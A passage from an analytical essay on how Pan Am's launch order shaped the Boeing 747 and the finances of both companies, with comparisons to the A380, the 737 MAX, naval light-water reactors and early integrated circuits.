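Pan Am received most of the early engines, so it ran into most of their early faults. Ronald Marasco, who managed Pan Am's 747 maintenance at Kennedy airport in New York, remembered engine rebuilds that often cost more than $1 million each. When an engine failed at a distant airport, Pan Am sometimes had to fly out a replacement carried under the wing of another 747. In April 1971 it brought Boeing, Pratt & Whitney, other airlines and the FAA together at its headquarters to review the engine problems and a long list of other faults, from the brakes to the escape slides. An improved engine appeared the same year, so airlines that bought later avoided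 some of the faults Pan Am had discovered at its own expense.

A broader group of first customers might not have prevented any of this. Lockheed launched its L-1011, another wide-body jet with a new high-bypass engine, on orders from several buyers at once. Its engine maker, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in 1971, and Lockheed survived with federal help. Spreading the first orders among several airlines does not ensure that a new engine works on time, but it might have given the 747 a less demanding schedule, because no single airline would have had so much to gain from being first.

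### Boeing's debt

Boeing also could not charge for aircraft without engines. In March 1970 the company had $800 million worth of 747s at Everett, either waiting for engines or in final preparation. If the airlines still owed half the price, Boeing was waiting for about $400 million, a third of the $1.2 billion it owed its banks at the worst point. That bank debt was a record for any company, and Boeing's total debt passed $2 billion.

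In 1970 Allen and his finance chief, Hal Haynes, asked the banks for more credit, and the banks refused. Boeing had few other options. Its share price was too low to raise money by selling stock, and because it owed more than its net worth, no other company was likely to want to merge with it. John Steiner, a Boeing vice-president, later wrote, "We have never revealed how close we got to the edge." Allen admitted that the 747 "was really too large a project for us."

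Boeing was also getting few new orders. The value of its airliner backlog fell from $3.2 billion in 1967 to $1.1 billion in 1969. It then went 17 months without selling an aircraft of any type to a major US airline. In the year and a half after September 1970 it sold only two 747s worldwide, even though airlines now had to pay just 30 percent before delivery instead of half. Total 747 orders stood at barely 200, too few to cover what the programme had cost.

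Boeing responded with layoffs that cut its commercial aircraft division from a peak of 83,700 employees in 1968 to 20,750 late in 1971. Unemployment in the Seattle area reached 14 percent, the highest in the country, and two real-estate men put up a billboard near the airport asking the last person to leave Seattle to turn out the lights.

Because the engines were late, aircraft sat at Everett unpaid for, and this caused a good part of Boeing's debt. But new orders were missing because airlines had already bought the aircraft they expected to need, and had no use for more when the recession of 1970 stopped traffic growing.

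Boeing's management also deserves some of the blame. Time's *Boeing captures the cruise missile contract and dominates world aviation* (1980) describes the company of the 1960s as "fat and sloppy" and too confident of winning big government contracts. Boeing hired 37,000 people in 1967 and let 25,000 go, and it built the 747 with its least experienced workers. It needed 25,000 people to build seven 747s a month in 1969, compared with 11,000 in 1980. Manufacturers get quicker with practice, but a fall that large suggests a good deal of waste at the start.

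By 1970, 28 airlines had ordered 186 aircraft, so Boeing was not dependent on one buyer. Pan Am's order had set the aircraft's size and timetable, but whether Boeing recovered its investment depended on the other airlines.

Boeing did recover, making a profit of $505 million in 1979, and more than 400 747s were flying by 1980. But its managers had become cautious. The Air Current's *Revisiting the Sporty Game 36 years later* quotes Allen's successor, T. Wilson, on why he would not let his designers give their next airliner a number: it "would imply we know what the hell we're doing to build and we don't."

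### How much of Pan Am's trouble came from the 747

The 747 cost Pan Am about $1 billion in all. The usual figure for the first 25 aircraft is $525 million. *The Plane that Almost Killed a Legend*, an online history from Yesterday's Airlines that relies partly on Robert Gandt's book *Skygods*, lists $175 million for eight more aircraft, $126 million for a rebuilt terminal at Kennedy airport and $98 million for a maintenance base there. Together these come to $924 million, and spare engines and ground equipment probably account for most of the rest.

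Pan Am's losses began before the 747 carried any passengers. The airline lost $26 million in 1969 and $48 million in 1970, according to Time's *Pan American* (1971). The website Yesterday's Airlines reports a further loss of $45.5 million in 1971 and puts the total for 1969 to 1976 at $364 million. Profits had been falling since 1967, and Time reported in early 1968 that Pan Am's shares were down 35 percent from their high of the year before. Shares in other airlines had fallen by between 23 and 45 percent, so investors were worried about the whole industry.

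In *A Study of the Financial History of the U.S. Scheduled Airlines*, a report for NASA, Wilcox (1975) blamed the industry's losses mainly on too many seats. Airlines generally had to fill about half their seats to break even. US airlines filled 58 percent when the first 747 orders came in, 50 percent when the aircraft entered service in January 1970, and 48.5 percent at the end of 1971. Most of the fall came before the 747 began carrying passengers.

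Wilcox traced the surplus to competition over the number of flights. Airlines believed that the one with the most flights on a route would win more than its share of the passengers. On a route with two airlines, one with 30 percent of the seats would typically get only about 20 percent of the traffic. An airline that cut back alone would lose customers, so none wanted to cut first.

Pan Am's order made this worse. Time observed that when one airline buys a new generation of aircraft, the others feel they must follow. The rush of orders in 1966 helped Boeing pay for the 747, but each plane added hundreds of seats to an industry that would soon have too many.

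The recession then hurt most major US airlines. In 1970 seven of the twelve lost money, and the twelve together lost $118 million. Pan Am's loss equaled about 40 percent of that, so it did much worse than most.

Pan Am's routes account for part of the difference. It had no domestic flights to bring passengers to its international ones, the government would not give it any, and it tried but failed to merge with an airline that had them. President Nixon awarded Pacific routes to several competitors, which let them onto Pan Am's most profitable runs. In 1969 TWA, which had a domestic network, carried more passengers across the Atlantic than Pan Am for the first time. Pan Am also paid high landing fees abroad, where fuel often cost 50 percent more than in the United States.

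By about 1972 the domestic airlines were recovering, but Pan Am was still losing money. Time's *Takeoff to Recovery* reported an official forecast of up to $350 million in pretax profit for the eleven largest domestic airlines, compared with $25 million the year before. Several of the eleven also flew 747s, which suggests that routes mattered a great deal. But none of them had bought nearly as many 747s as Pan Am, so the size of its order may also have mattered.

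The oil shock of 1973 was outside Pan Am's control. Until the last quarter of that year, the airline was heading for its first profit since the 1960s. Then its fuel price rose 8.8 cents a gallon, to 23.3 cents, which added $31.4 million to its fuel bill, and it lost $18.4 million for the year. Based on the figures in Time's *Can Pan American Survive?* (1974), it would have made about $13 million before tax without the increase. TWA lost more than Pan Am in the first half of 1974, though it had ordered fewer than half as many 747s.

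The 747 order's share of the damage to Pan Am came mostly from debt and unreliable engines. Pan Am owed more than $1 billion in 1971. By Wilcox's figures, US airlines paid an average of about 5 percent interest on their long-term debt in 1970. At that rate, Pan Am's interest would have been over $50 million a year, more than it lost in either 1970 or 1971. Engine-related delays and cancellations cost another $2.5 million a month, according to Yesterday's Airlines, or $30 million if that continued for a year.

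These sums exaggerate the effect of the order, because not all the debt was for 747s, and Pan Am would have had to buy other aircraft to replace or add to its 707s. But it could have bought those in smaller numbers and stopped when traffic slowed. An airline that has already committed $1 billion is much less able to survive a recession. In October 1975 Pan Am avoided bankruptcy by persuading its lenders to accept more 747s as security.

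The 747 order probably made a bad few years dangerous for Pan Am, but it did not destroy the airline by itself. Pan Am became profitable again after 1976 and flew until 1991. American Heritage's *1960s Pan American World Airways* (2024) says the deregulation of US airlines in 1978 played a large part in its final decline by exposing it to cheaper competitors.

### Two forecasts built into the aircraft

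Pan Am and Boeing had sized the 747 on the assumption that traffic would keep growing by more than 10 percent a year. For a while it grew faster. Wilcox puts average growth for US airlines at over 16 percent a year between 1962 and 1968. Pan Am's own traffic grew in four years by about as much as Trippe had predicted for five. Then, just as the aircraft arrived, growth across the industry fell to about 6 percent a year.

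The slowdown did particular harm because Boeing had sized the 747 for the traffic forecast for 1974, so the aircraft was bound to be too big at first. Traffic that grows 11 percent a year rises by about 52 percent in four years, but at 6 percent a year the same rise takes a little over seven. An airline that had planned to fly with empty seats until 1974 would have had to wait until 1977 to fill them, paying interest the whole time.

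Wilcox found that airlines, manufacturers and regulators all failed to foresee the slowdown, so Boeing would probably have heard the same forecast from any airline it asked. Depending on one buyer therefore does not explain the mistake, but Pan Am's order did commit a great deal of money to the forecast very early.

The supersonic forecast had more visible weaknesses, and Trippe had helped to make it seem likely. In June 1963 he announced that Pan Am was taking options on the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. President Kennedy called for an American SST the next day. The government asked manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development costs, and they objected. Allen, Boeing's president, was especially blunt. His unwillingness to put up a quarter of the money suggests that he did not think the SST was a safe bet.

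Noise was also a problem. In 1964 the FAA and the Air Force flew supersonic fighters over Oklahoma City every day for six months to see whether people would get used to sonic booms. By the end, 27 percent of residents said they could not live with the booms, and about 4,900 people had filed claims for damage. These results were available before Pan Am signed for the 747.

But they did less to discredit the forecast for Pan Am than for a domestic airline, because sonic booms matter much less over the sea, where most of Pan Am's long routes lay. Boeing and the FAA thought they could sell 500 SSTs even if the aircraft never flew supersonically over land. According to Air & Space Magazine's *A New Dawn, Partially Realized*, Pan Am was advertising the 747, the Concorde and Boeing's SST together in 1969. Time still expected the American SST to be flying by the late 1970s or early 1980s. Congress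 stopped paying for it in 1971, and Pan Am gave up its Concordes in January 1973.

Defenders of the deal reply that this mistaken forecast led to the 747's long use as a freighter. The Pan Am Historical Foundation expects the remaining freighters to fly for another 20 to 25 years and the passenger versions for about ten.

Some of this was foresight. Trippe was strongly interested in air freight for its own sake, and with good reason. Time estimated in 1970 that an all-cargo 747 could cut the cost of sending a ton from Dallas to Tokyo from $340 to $135. Making the 747 convertible could also be a good decision even if the forecast behind it was bad, because Pan Am could use the planes for cargo if the SST arrived and keep filling them with passengers if it did not.

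The scale of the success was luck. Nobody in 1966 planned for large twin-engined jets to take the 747's passengers decades later, and most of the freighters still flying are a much later model, many of them converted from passenger use. Pan Am gained little from being right, because it carried the extra weight through its worst years and shut down before most of the benefit arrived.

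## The case that Pan Am's influence is overstated

Sceptics doubt that Pan Am greatly influenced the 747's design, though both admirers and critics of the order assume it did. The aircraft's shape is some evidence for the sceptics' view, since Trippe wanted two full passenger decks, one above the other, but Boeing built one wide deck with a hump on top.

### Trippe's double-decker

Trippe imagined a huge plane with double rows of windows, like an ocean liner, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *The Evolving 747*. Boeing's engineers tried hard to design one. Aviation Week's *From Safety To Simulation* describes how they stacked one 193-inch-wide fuselage on top of another. That design would not hold the 350 or more passengers Pan Am wanted, so they widened the upper deck to 197 inches and the lower to 209. In the largest early design that Aviation Week lists, 263 of about 433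 passengers would have sat on the upper deck.

Sources disagree on who suggested the double-decker. Sutter told AirlineReporter that the request came from Pan Am, "mainly Trippe". Borger remembers Boeing presenting the design to Pan Am in September 1965. Van Hinte writes in *The Unexpected Success of the Boeing 747* that many of Sutter's staff also expected a double-decker, because shipbuilders made liners bigger by adding decks. Both companies probably had the same obvious idea.

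Sutter considered the double-deck design a "turkey". Everyone had to be able to evacuate within 90 seconds, but people on the upper deck would have had to jump onto slides from a great height. Ground crews would have found the aircraft awkward to load and service, and its hold would have been small for its size. Stacking the cabin also made the fuselage short for such a big wing, which would have given the tail less leverage.

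Sutter took a risk in saying no to Trippe. Boeing's senior managers wanted to keep Trippe happy, according to a review of Sutter's memoir in Kirkus Reviews, and van Hinte says that Sutter could have been replaced by someone who would draw the double-decker. Sutter won, but the episode is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because a customer is powerful if an engineer has to fear for his job when he disagrees with it.

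Trippe's own cargo requirement helped Sutter. The lower deck of the enlarged double-decker Trippe wanted was 209 inches (17.4 feet) across, slightly less than the circle needed to hold two of his containers side by side. The aircraft could have carried them only in single file, which would have made it an inefficient freighter.

The cargo requirement may not have been only Trippe's. Sutter told Chavanne that making the 747 a good freighter was "one of the decisions we made", after listening to Trippe and the other airlines. Like Trippe, Sutter's team expected supersonic aircraft to take the passengers, so it would have had its own reasons to plan for freight. Aviation Week reports that Borger worried about the design leaning too far towards cargo because of Boeing's military work. In his own account, though, Borger says Pan Am insisted on the containers. Perhaps he and Trippe wanted somewhat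 different aircraft.

### How Boeing persuaded him

Accounts differ on how Boeing persuaded Pan Am to give up the double-decker. The journalist Clive Irving, who wrote a history of the 747, told AirlineReporter that Boeing's team took a rope into Pan Am's boardroom with two knots tied nineteen feet apart. The Pan Am Historical Foundation says that Milt Heinemann, a Boeing engineer, arrived with a 20-foot clothesline and found that the boardroom happened to be exactly that wide. In van Hinte's version, Heinemann deliberately reserved a room of the right width. Boeing's historian, Michael Lombardi, says in Aviation Week that Sutter instead took Trippe and his colleagues up into a mock-up of the double-decker and had them look down at the floor.

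The dates fit the boardroom account better than the mock-up account. Aviation Week reported the single deck in February 1966. Van Hinte says Trippe made his final choice later, between two full-size mock-ups at Everett, but Boeing did not buy the Everett site until June, two months after Pan Am had signed the contract. The visit Lombardi describes could have taken place earlier at another plant, or people may have confused it with Trippe's later visit to the single-deck mock-up, when he claimed the space behind the cockpit for passengers. The date of that later visit is also uncertain. Borger puts it some time after the contract, and Irving, in The Daily Beast's *The Sexy Dream of the 747* (2014), puts it in 1968.

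The timing of the change matters more than the rope. Sutter recalled that his team conceived the wide deck "right near the contract signing". If he was right, Trippe signed the letter of intent in December 1965 before anyone had settled the aircraft's shape. The letter committed Boeing to a range, a speed, a weight and a number of passengers, but left Sutter free to find a better way to meet them.

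Boeing's people have never agreed on who thought of the wide deck, but all the candidates worked for Boeing. In Aviation History, Irving calls Rowland Brown, who headed the configuration group, the true father of the wide-body. In his telling, Brown looked at scores of layouts, then put two cargo pallets side by side, drew a circle around them and added two aisles. Van Hinte credits Sutter and Heinemann. In APEX's *In Profile*, Sutter credited his team, whom he had sent "into the back room" to find something better. Brown might have settled the question, but he was the only leading 747 engineer to refuse Irving an interview.

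### What the Air Force had already paid for

Aviation Week reported that by late 1964 Boeing was considering a large airliner with the high-bypass engines then in development for the Air Force, some months before Pratt & Whitney told Pan Am about its 41,000-pound-thrust engine. So Boeing did not get the idea of a very big jet from Pan Am, although Pan Am may have given it the confidence to build one.

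The Air Force wanted a four-engine transport that could carry tanks, so each engine had to be far more powerful than any then flying. Its money made such engines likely even if no airline asked for them. Borger, who had no reason to play down Pan Am's part, wrote that transport aircraft are "invariably designed around available engines". In a passage of his memoir quoted by the Pan Am Historical Foundation, Sutter compares the coming engines to "money in the bank" and says they let him think as big as he liked.

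The contest also left Boeing with designers who were used to thinking on that scale. The London Review of Books' *Wide Body*, a 1993 review of Irving's history, says that the giant transport had been Boeing's idea, and that Lockheed won the contract with help from a senator from Georgia, where the company had promised to build a factory. Boeing then had a large design team with nothing to build.

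The raised cockpit and the nose door probably came from the same contest. The Air Force wanted a transport that loaded from the front into a hold 17 feet wide, enough for two 8-foot containers side by side. Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed all moved the cockpit above the hold to make room for the door. By the time Pan Am asked to load containers through the nose, Boeing had already worked on the problem.

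Sutter disagreed. He told AirlineReporter that Boeing's military design would have made "a very lousy airliner" and that his team started over, keeping little except the engines. But Aviation Week reports that the first 747 studies used a scaled-down version of the fuselage Boeing had offered to the Air Force. Both accounts can be true, because Sutter dropped that fuselage along with the double-decker, and the finished 747 has its wing at the bottom of the body instead of the top. His engineers still drew on the military work in deciding where to put the cockpit on an aircraft that opens at the front.

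The military work could not have produced the 747 by itself. Heppenheimer gives the planned cruising speed of Lockheed's C-5A as 506 mph, about 90 mph slower than the Mach 0.90 that Boeing promised Pan Am. The C-5A could also land on short, unpaved strips, an ability that airlines didn't need and that would have raised their costs.

The limits of the Air Force's influence are clearest in the engine. General Electric had planned to sell its TF-39 engine to airlines after the Air Force had paid for the basic development. But the TF-39 was too noisy for an airliner, and making it quieter would have required a second development effort, which General Electric refused to take on while it was working for the Air Force.

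Pratt & Whitney, by contrast, had no military work to put first, and it had nearly the whole market for airliner engines to defend. If General Electric had put an engine on the first very large airliner, Pratt & Whitney might have lost much of that market. Supplying the 747 turned out to be a good bet, because Pratt & Whitney's JT9D was the plane's only engine for seven years.

The sceptics' case is weaker on the engine. According to Borger, Pratt & Whitney offered the JT9D in early 1966, after Pan Am and Boeing had signed the letter of intent. The prospect of Pan Am's order seems to have given the engine maker a reason to go ahead, as a military contract usually did.

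### Other people who changed the aircraft

In Aviation History, Irving names three decisions that could have wrecked the programme if someone had got them wrong. Pan Am made one of them, when Trippe demanded 80 more inches of fuselage because every aircraft he had bought from Boeing had turned out too small in its first version. The extra length added three rows of seats and 7,500 pounds. The other two decisions were Brown's wide deck and Ed Wells's instruction to enlarge the wing so that Boeing could stretch the aircraft again later.

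Pan Am also had little to do with some of the hardest engineering. In wind-tunnel tests, the 747's nose pitched up suddenly at high speed because the wing was too flexible. Redesigning the wing could have delayed Boeing by a year. W. T. Hamilton, Boeing's senior wing designer, instead fixed the problem by twisting the outer part of the wing, starting at the outboard engine.

The engine mounting is a less successful example. Langston (2011), who worked on the JT9D as a young engineer, explains that the casings bent because Boeing had specified a single mounting point on the outer edge of the turbine casing, about 25 inches above the engine's line of thrust. At the take-off thrust of about 43,500 pounds, this put a twisting force of roughly 90,000 pound-feet on a thin metal shell. The shell went out of round, and the blades inside rubbed against it. Pratt & Whitney tried stiffening rings, which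 did not help. Its engineers then found that if they took the thrust at two points, 90 to 120 degrees apart around the casing, the two distortions largely cancelled out.

Pan Am had agreed to the original mounting, but an airline was unlikely to find the fault in advance. Pratt & Whitney had missed it despite building the engine and knowing how Boeing would mount it. Pan Am had even less chance of catching the weak main shaft, which Pratt & Whitney kept from Boeing too.

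Other airlines influenced the design too. Boeing opened its design reviews to every 747 customer and sent them all a weekly report during the flight tests. BOAC placed a much smaller order than Pan Am but still got the sound-absorbing engine lining it asked for, because it was passing on a demand from London's airport, which other customers also needed to use.

### Did any airline ever have more influence?

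Pan Am's admirers often repeat a claim from Irving's history, *Wide-Body*, that the airline influenced the 747 more than any single airline has influenced an aircraft before or since. Irving had good evidence about the 747. The Kirkus review of the book says he seems to have had unrestricted access to company records, and he interviewed more than 20 of the engineers who led the programme, who had no obvious motive to exaggerate a customer's role. But these sources cover only the 747, while the claim compares it with every other aircraft.

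To support this claim, someone would have to measure influence in the same way for several airliners. One method would be to count the change orders each airline requested, but that would treat a new ashtray and a new deck as equals. It would be better to compare how much weight each change added. The Pan Am Historical Foundation says that the empty 747 gained more than 34,000 pounds in the year to March 1967. Trippe's lounge and his longer fuselage together added 11,920 pounds. If both came after the contract, they accounted for about 35 percent of the gain, while BOAC's half-ton lining accounted for about 3 percent.

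A third of the growth is a lot for one customer, and that figure excludes whatever Boeing had to strengthen as a result. But to test Irving's claim, somebody would need to compare the 747 with the Stratocruiser, which Pan Am also helped to design, and with later aircraft such as the Boeing 777, on which several airlines worked with Boeing from the start. Until then, the claim is an expert's impression, though it may well be right.

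Blake, Pan Am's man at the factory, says that Irving got some details wrong. According to Blake, Irving wrote that Pan Am demanded that a 747 appear in its colours at the Paris Air Show in June 1969. Blake says that Pan Am did not want the aircraft to go, because it had flown for only about 10 hours by late May. He also says that it was already in Pan Am's colours apart from the logo. Boeing alone decided to send it. Blake also rejects Irving's account of a flight that November with Najeeb Halaby at the controls. He was on board, thought the manoeuvres normal for a demonstration, and did not remember Halaby complaining about the aircraft's performance.

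Blake was writing 30 years later and was loyal to Pan Am, so his memory does not settle either point. But his version of the Paris story makes Pan Am look less powerful than Irving's does. In Blake's version, Boeing flew the aircraft to France against Pan Am's wishes, even though the airline had ordered it and had paid, or was about to pay, half its price.

### Requirements, solutions and vetoes

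Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "influence" for three different powers. A customer can set requirements (what the aircraft must do), choose solutions (how it will do it), or veto a proposal without having to offer a better one. Pan Am had all three powers at some point, but rarely to the same degree.

During 1965 Pan Am mainly set requirements. It wanted more than 350 seats, enough range for its routes, and a 30 percent cut in the cost of crossing an ocean. Its veto was the option to buy from someone else. Early that year Trippe warned Allen that he might order stretched DC-8s from Douglas unless Boeing considered a larger plane. Boeing and the engine makers came up with the solutions, drawing on their work for the Air Force.

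Between the letter of intent and the contract, Boeing replaced the fuselage and the engine. Pan Am's veto was strongest in these months because it had not yet signed the contract, and Trippe could have insisted on his double-decker or gone to another manufacturer. He accepted the new shape but kept the requirements. Pan Am did choose one important design solution, loading cargo through the nose.

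After April 1966 Pan Am could no longer back out cheaply, but it had a written specification and the right to approve changes to it. It kept adding requirements, as other airlines now did too, and chose a few more solutions, such as the lounge and the third navigation unit. Its veto worked on the flaps, where a guarantee supported it, but failed on the cabin wiring.

By the end of 1969, the design was finished and Pan Am had already paid half the price. The airline could only accept or refuse an aircraft, and it chose to accept and argue about the money.

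## Other technologies with one powerful early buyer

The 747 sold for half a century but nearly ruined the two companies that launched it, so both admirers and critics of Pan Am's order can cite it. Other technologies with a powerful early buyer had more clearly good or bad results. They can be compared by what the buyer wanted, how it got it, what the maker gave up and who bought afterwards.

### Emirates and the Airbus A380

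The A380 was close to the full double-decker that Juan Trippe had wanted. Airbus launched it in December 2000 on 50 orders from six customers, but it came to depend on one airline because the others stopped ordering. Emirates, the state-owned airline of Dubai, took 123 (49 percent) of the 251 that Airbus delivered. Singapore Airlines, the next-largest customer, took 24.

Emirates wanted very large aircraft because it flew passengers between continents through a single hub, where it could fill a plane with travellers from dozens of cities. Few other airlines worked that way. *Airbus Ends Production of A380 Superjumbo After Emirates Rethinks Order* (Katz and Kammel, 2019) reports that the A380 never won broad support from airlines, which preferred smaller jets that burned less fuel.

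Emirates had some influence over Airbus because its repeated orders could keep the A380 production line open. But when it pressed Airbus in the mid-2010s for a version with new, more economical engines, Airbus declined because it could not find enough other buyers to justify the cost.

In February 2018 Emirates signed a contract for 20 more A380s, with options on another 16. The package was worth $16 billion at list prices, and according to Business Traveller's *Airbus confirms it will stop building the A380* (2019), people welcomed it as a deal that could save the programme. A year later Emirates cut its total order from 162 aircraft to 123, with only 14 left to deliver, and ordered 70 smaller Airbus wide-bodies. Airbus (2019) announced that it had no substantial backlog left and would stop deliveries in 2021. Between 3,000 and 3,500 jobs were at risk.

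Wings Magazine's *Airbus to cease A380 production* (2019) cites a CNN figure of $25 billion for developing the A380. That is about $100 million for each of 251 aircraft. The 2018 package averages $444 million per aircraft, but airlines usually pay far less than the list price, so Airbus had little chance of earning the money back.

Without Emirates' orders, Airbus would probably have closed the A380 line years earlier, so it would be unfair to blame Emirates for the closure. Bizcommunity's *Emirates reduces A380 order, major blow to Airbus* quotes Emirates' chairman, Sheikh Ahmed bin Saeed Al Maktoum, as "sad that the programme could not be sustained." Airbus's mistake was to keep hoping that other airlines would eventually want the A380 as Emirates did. Pan Am's order for the 747 had quickly brought orders from other airlines, but Emirates' repeat orders brought hardly any.

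### Southwest and the Boeing 737 MAX

Southwest Airlines flies only Boeing 737s. When Boeing began to develop the 737 MAX, Southwest wanted its pilots to be able to switch between it and the previous version, the 737 NG, without training in a flight simulator. Training a whole airline's pilots in simulators is slow and expensive. Even in January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots.

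According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing contractually agreed in December 2011 to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the MAX and the earlier 737 "interchangeably" for any reason. If the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also pay for the training beyond 10 hours.

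The committee's staff calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. They seem to have counted the 34 aircraft Southwest already had, the 246 it had on firm order and 115 that it only had an option to buy. Without the options, the penalty comes to $280 million, or $1 million per aircraft. That was about 1 percent of the price of each aircraft, judging by an order the Indonesian airline Lion Air placed in November 2011. It ordered 230 Boeing 737s, most of them MAXs, for $22 billion, or about $96 million each.

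Boeing had a bigger reason to avoid simulator training. It was selling the MAX to every airline on the same promise. In March 2014 a Boeing employee wrote that the company had told all its customers they would not need it. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision on the training until August 2016.

The promise affected software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the NG, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could now push it higher still and risk a stall. MCAS was meant to bring the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a wrong reading could cause it to push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

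In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found that Boeing never shared this result with the FAA, airlines or pilots. In June 2013, Boeing employees worried in writing that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

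The committee's staff also concluded that the no-simulator goal kept safety features off the aircraft. They cited synthetic airspeed, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other data to check its sensors. Boeing feared that adding it would make simulator training necessary.

Faulty sensors set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators grounded the MAX around the world, including Southwest's 34. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, which Southwest had bargained to avoid.

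It is harder to say how much of this Southwest caused. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told investigators that they had been largely unaware of the contract. Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its employees repeatedly named it to regulators and customers as a new system. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and its judgements about motive deserve some caution. But one of the two managers, the chief project engineer, called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". There is strong evidence that this goal affected the aircraft, but only weak evidence that Southwest's penalty created it. More likely, Southwest attached a penalty to a goal that most airlines with large 737 fleets shared.

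Shortly after the FAA certified the 737 MAX, one airline considered requiring simulator training for its pilots, but Boeing persuaded it not to.

When Pan Am refused the simpler flaps, it also held Boeing to a number, the stall speed, which directly affects safety. Southwest's number instead measured the cost of training, and Boeing worked hard to protect it, sacrificing things that no customer had written into a contract.

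### The US Navy and the light-water reactor

In the early 1950s the US Navy wanted a nuclear reactor for submarines. The reactor had to be compact and very reliable, but it did not have to produce cheap electricity. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose a light-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

Light water is ordinary water. In these reactors it carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. It also absorbs some neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium. Enriched uranium was expensive to make, but the United States already had enrichment plants for its nuclear weapons. Britain and France built reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry the heat. Canada used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Both types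 could run on natural uranium.

The navy got its reactor by paying for the development, and the makers gave up very little. Westinghouse, which built the *Nautilus* reactor, gained experience it could use elsewhere. When the US government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover's group and Westinghouse, who adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. From 1963, Westinghouse and General Electric, which had its own light-water design, offered utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them to win the market. Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

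Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors became dominant through lock-in, in which an early choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if a better option exists. In his account, engineers considered light water inferior to other reactor types for producing electricity, but the navy had given it a large head start. By the time its competitors were ready for the market, it was too well established to displace. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* similarly reports that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate and that light water won for largely non-technical reasons.

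The economist Brian Arthur developed the theory behind this in the 1980s. It depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because builders learn from each plant how to make the next one more cheaply.

Suppose there are two types of reactor, A and B, and the first plant of either type costs $100 million. Each A that somebody builds makes the next A $2 million cheaper, and each B makes the next B $3 million cheaper. With equal experience, B is the better technology. But a navy has already built five As for reasons of its own. Civilian buyers now face these prices, in millions of dollars:

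| Civilian buyer | Price of A, if all earlier buyers chose A | Price of B, if all earlier buyers chose A | Price of B, if all earlier buyers chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 88 | 100 | 97 |
| 11th | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 21st | 50 | 100 | 40 |

The first buyer saves $10 million by choosing A, which makes A cheaper for the second buyer and gives that buyer even more reason to choose it. Each buyer chooses sensibly, but the 21st pays $50 million for a plant that could have cost $40 million. To avoid this, the first ten buyers would have had to choose B and pay $55 million more between them (10 + 9 + 8 and so on, down to 1). Ten separate utilities have no reason to do that for the benefit of later buyers, but a government or a single utility planning to build 30 plants might.

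The theory can be challenged here because the example assumes that everyone knows how fast B would improve, which nobody can know before building many Bs. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that harmful lock-in is common, argue that a lasting choice counts as an error only if people could have known at the time of a better one that was worth the cost of switching.

Critics can also point to countries that tried the alternatives and later chose light water. Britain ordered Dungeness B, the first of its advanced gas-cooled reactors, in 1965, but it didn't produce power until 1983. Britain later chose light water for Sizewell B. France had designed its own gas-cooled reactors and had strong patriotic reasons to keep them, but it gave them up for light water in 1969.

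Supporters of Cowan's view can reply that the theory predicts this, since the alternatives had less money and practice behind them. Canada's heavy-water reactors, which had steady government support, worked well. But no result could count against the theory if success is taken as evidence that a technology was good and failure is always blamed on a lack of practice. The navy very probably gave light water its lead, though American enrichment plants and the manufacturers' cut-price contracts also helped it win. It is much less certain that the world ended up with a worse reactor.

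### Military and space buyers of early integrated circuits

Integrated circuits are the best example of a technology with a dominant early buyer. In an integrated circuit, transistors and other components are made on a single piece of semiconductor instead of being wired together as separate parts. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon worked out how to manufacture them in quantity.

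Private companies were doubtful about integrated circuits. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Then, in 1962, NASA chose them for the prototype of the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon followed with the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic credits these two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production.

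Both buyers wanted electronics that were small, light and, above all, reliable. By 1964, the circuits in Apollo computers had run for 19 million hours with only two failures, one of them caused by moving the computer.

An online history, History of Computer Communications, gives the figures for total shipments and government purchases. Subtracting one from the other gives the civilian market:

| Year | All shipments ($ million) | US government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
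|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government was the only customer in 1962, but civilian buyers overtook it in 1967. This was faster than people in the industry expected. In 1964 Noyce thought that military and space uses might still account for 55 percent of the market in 1970. Government purchases rose every year, but civilian purchases grew much faster.

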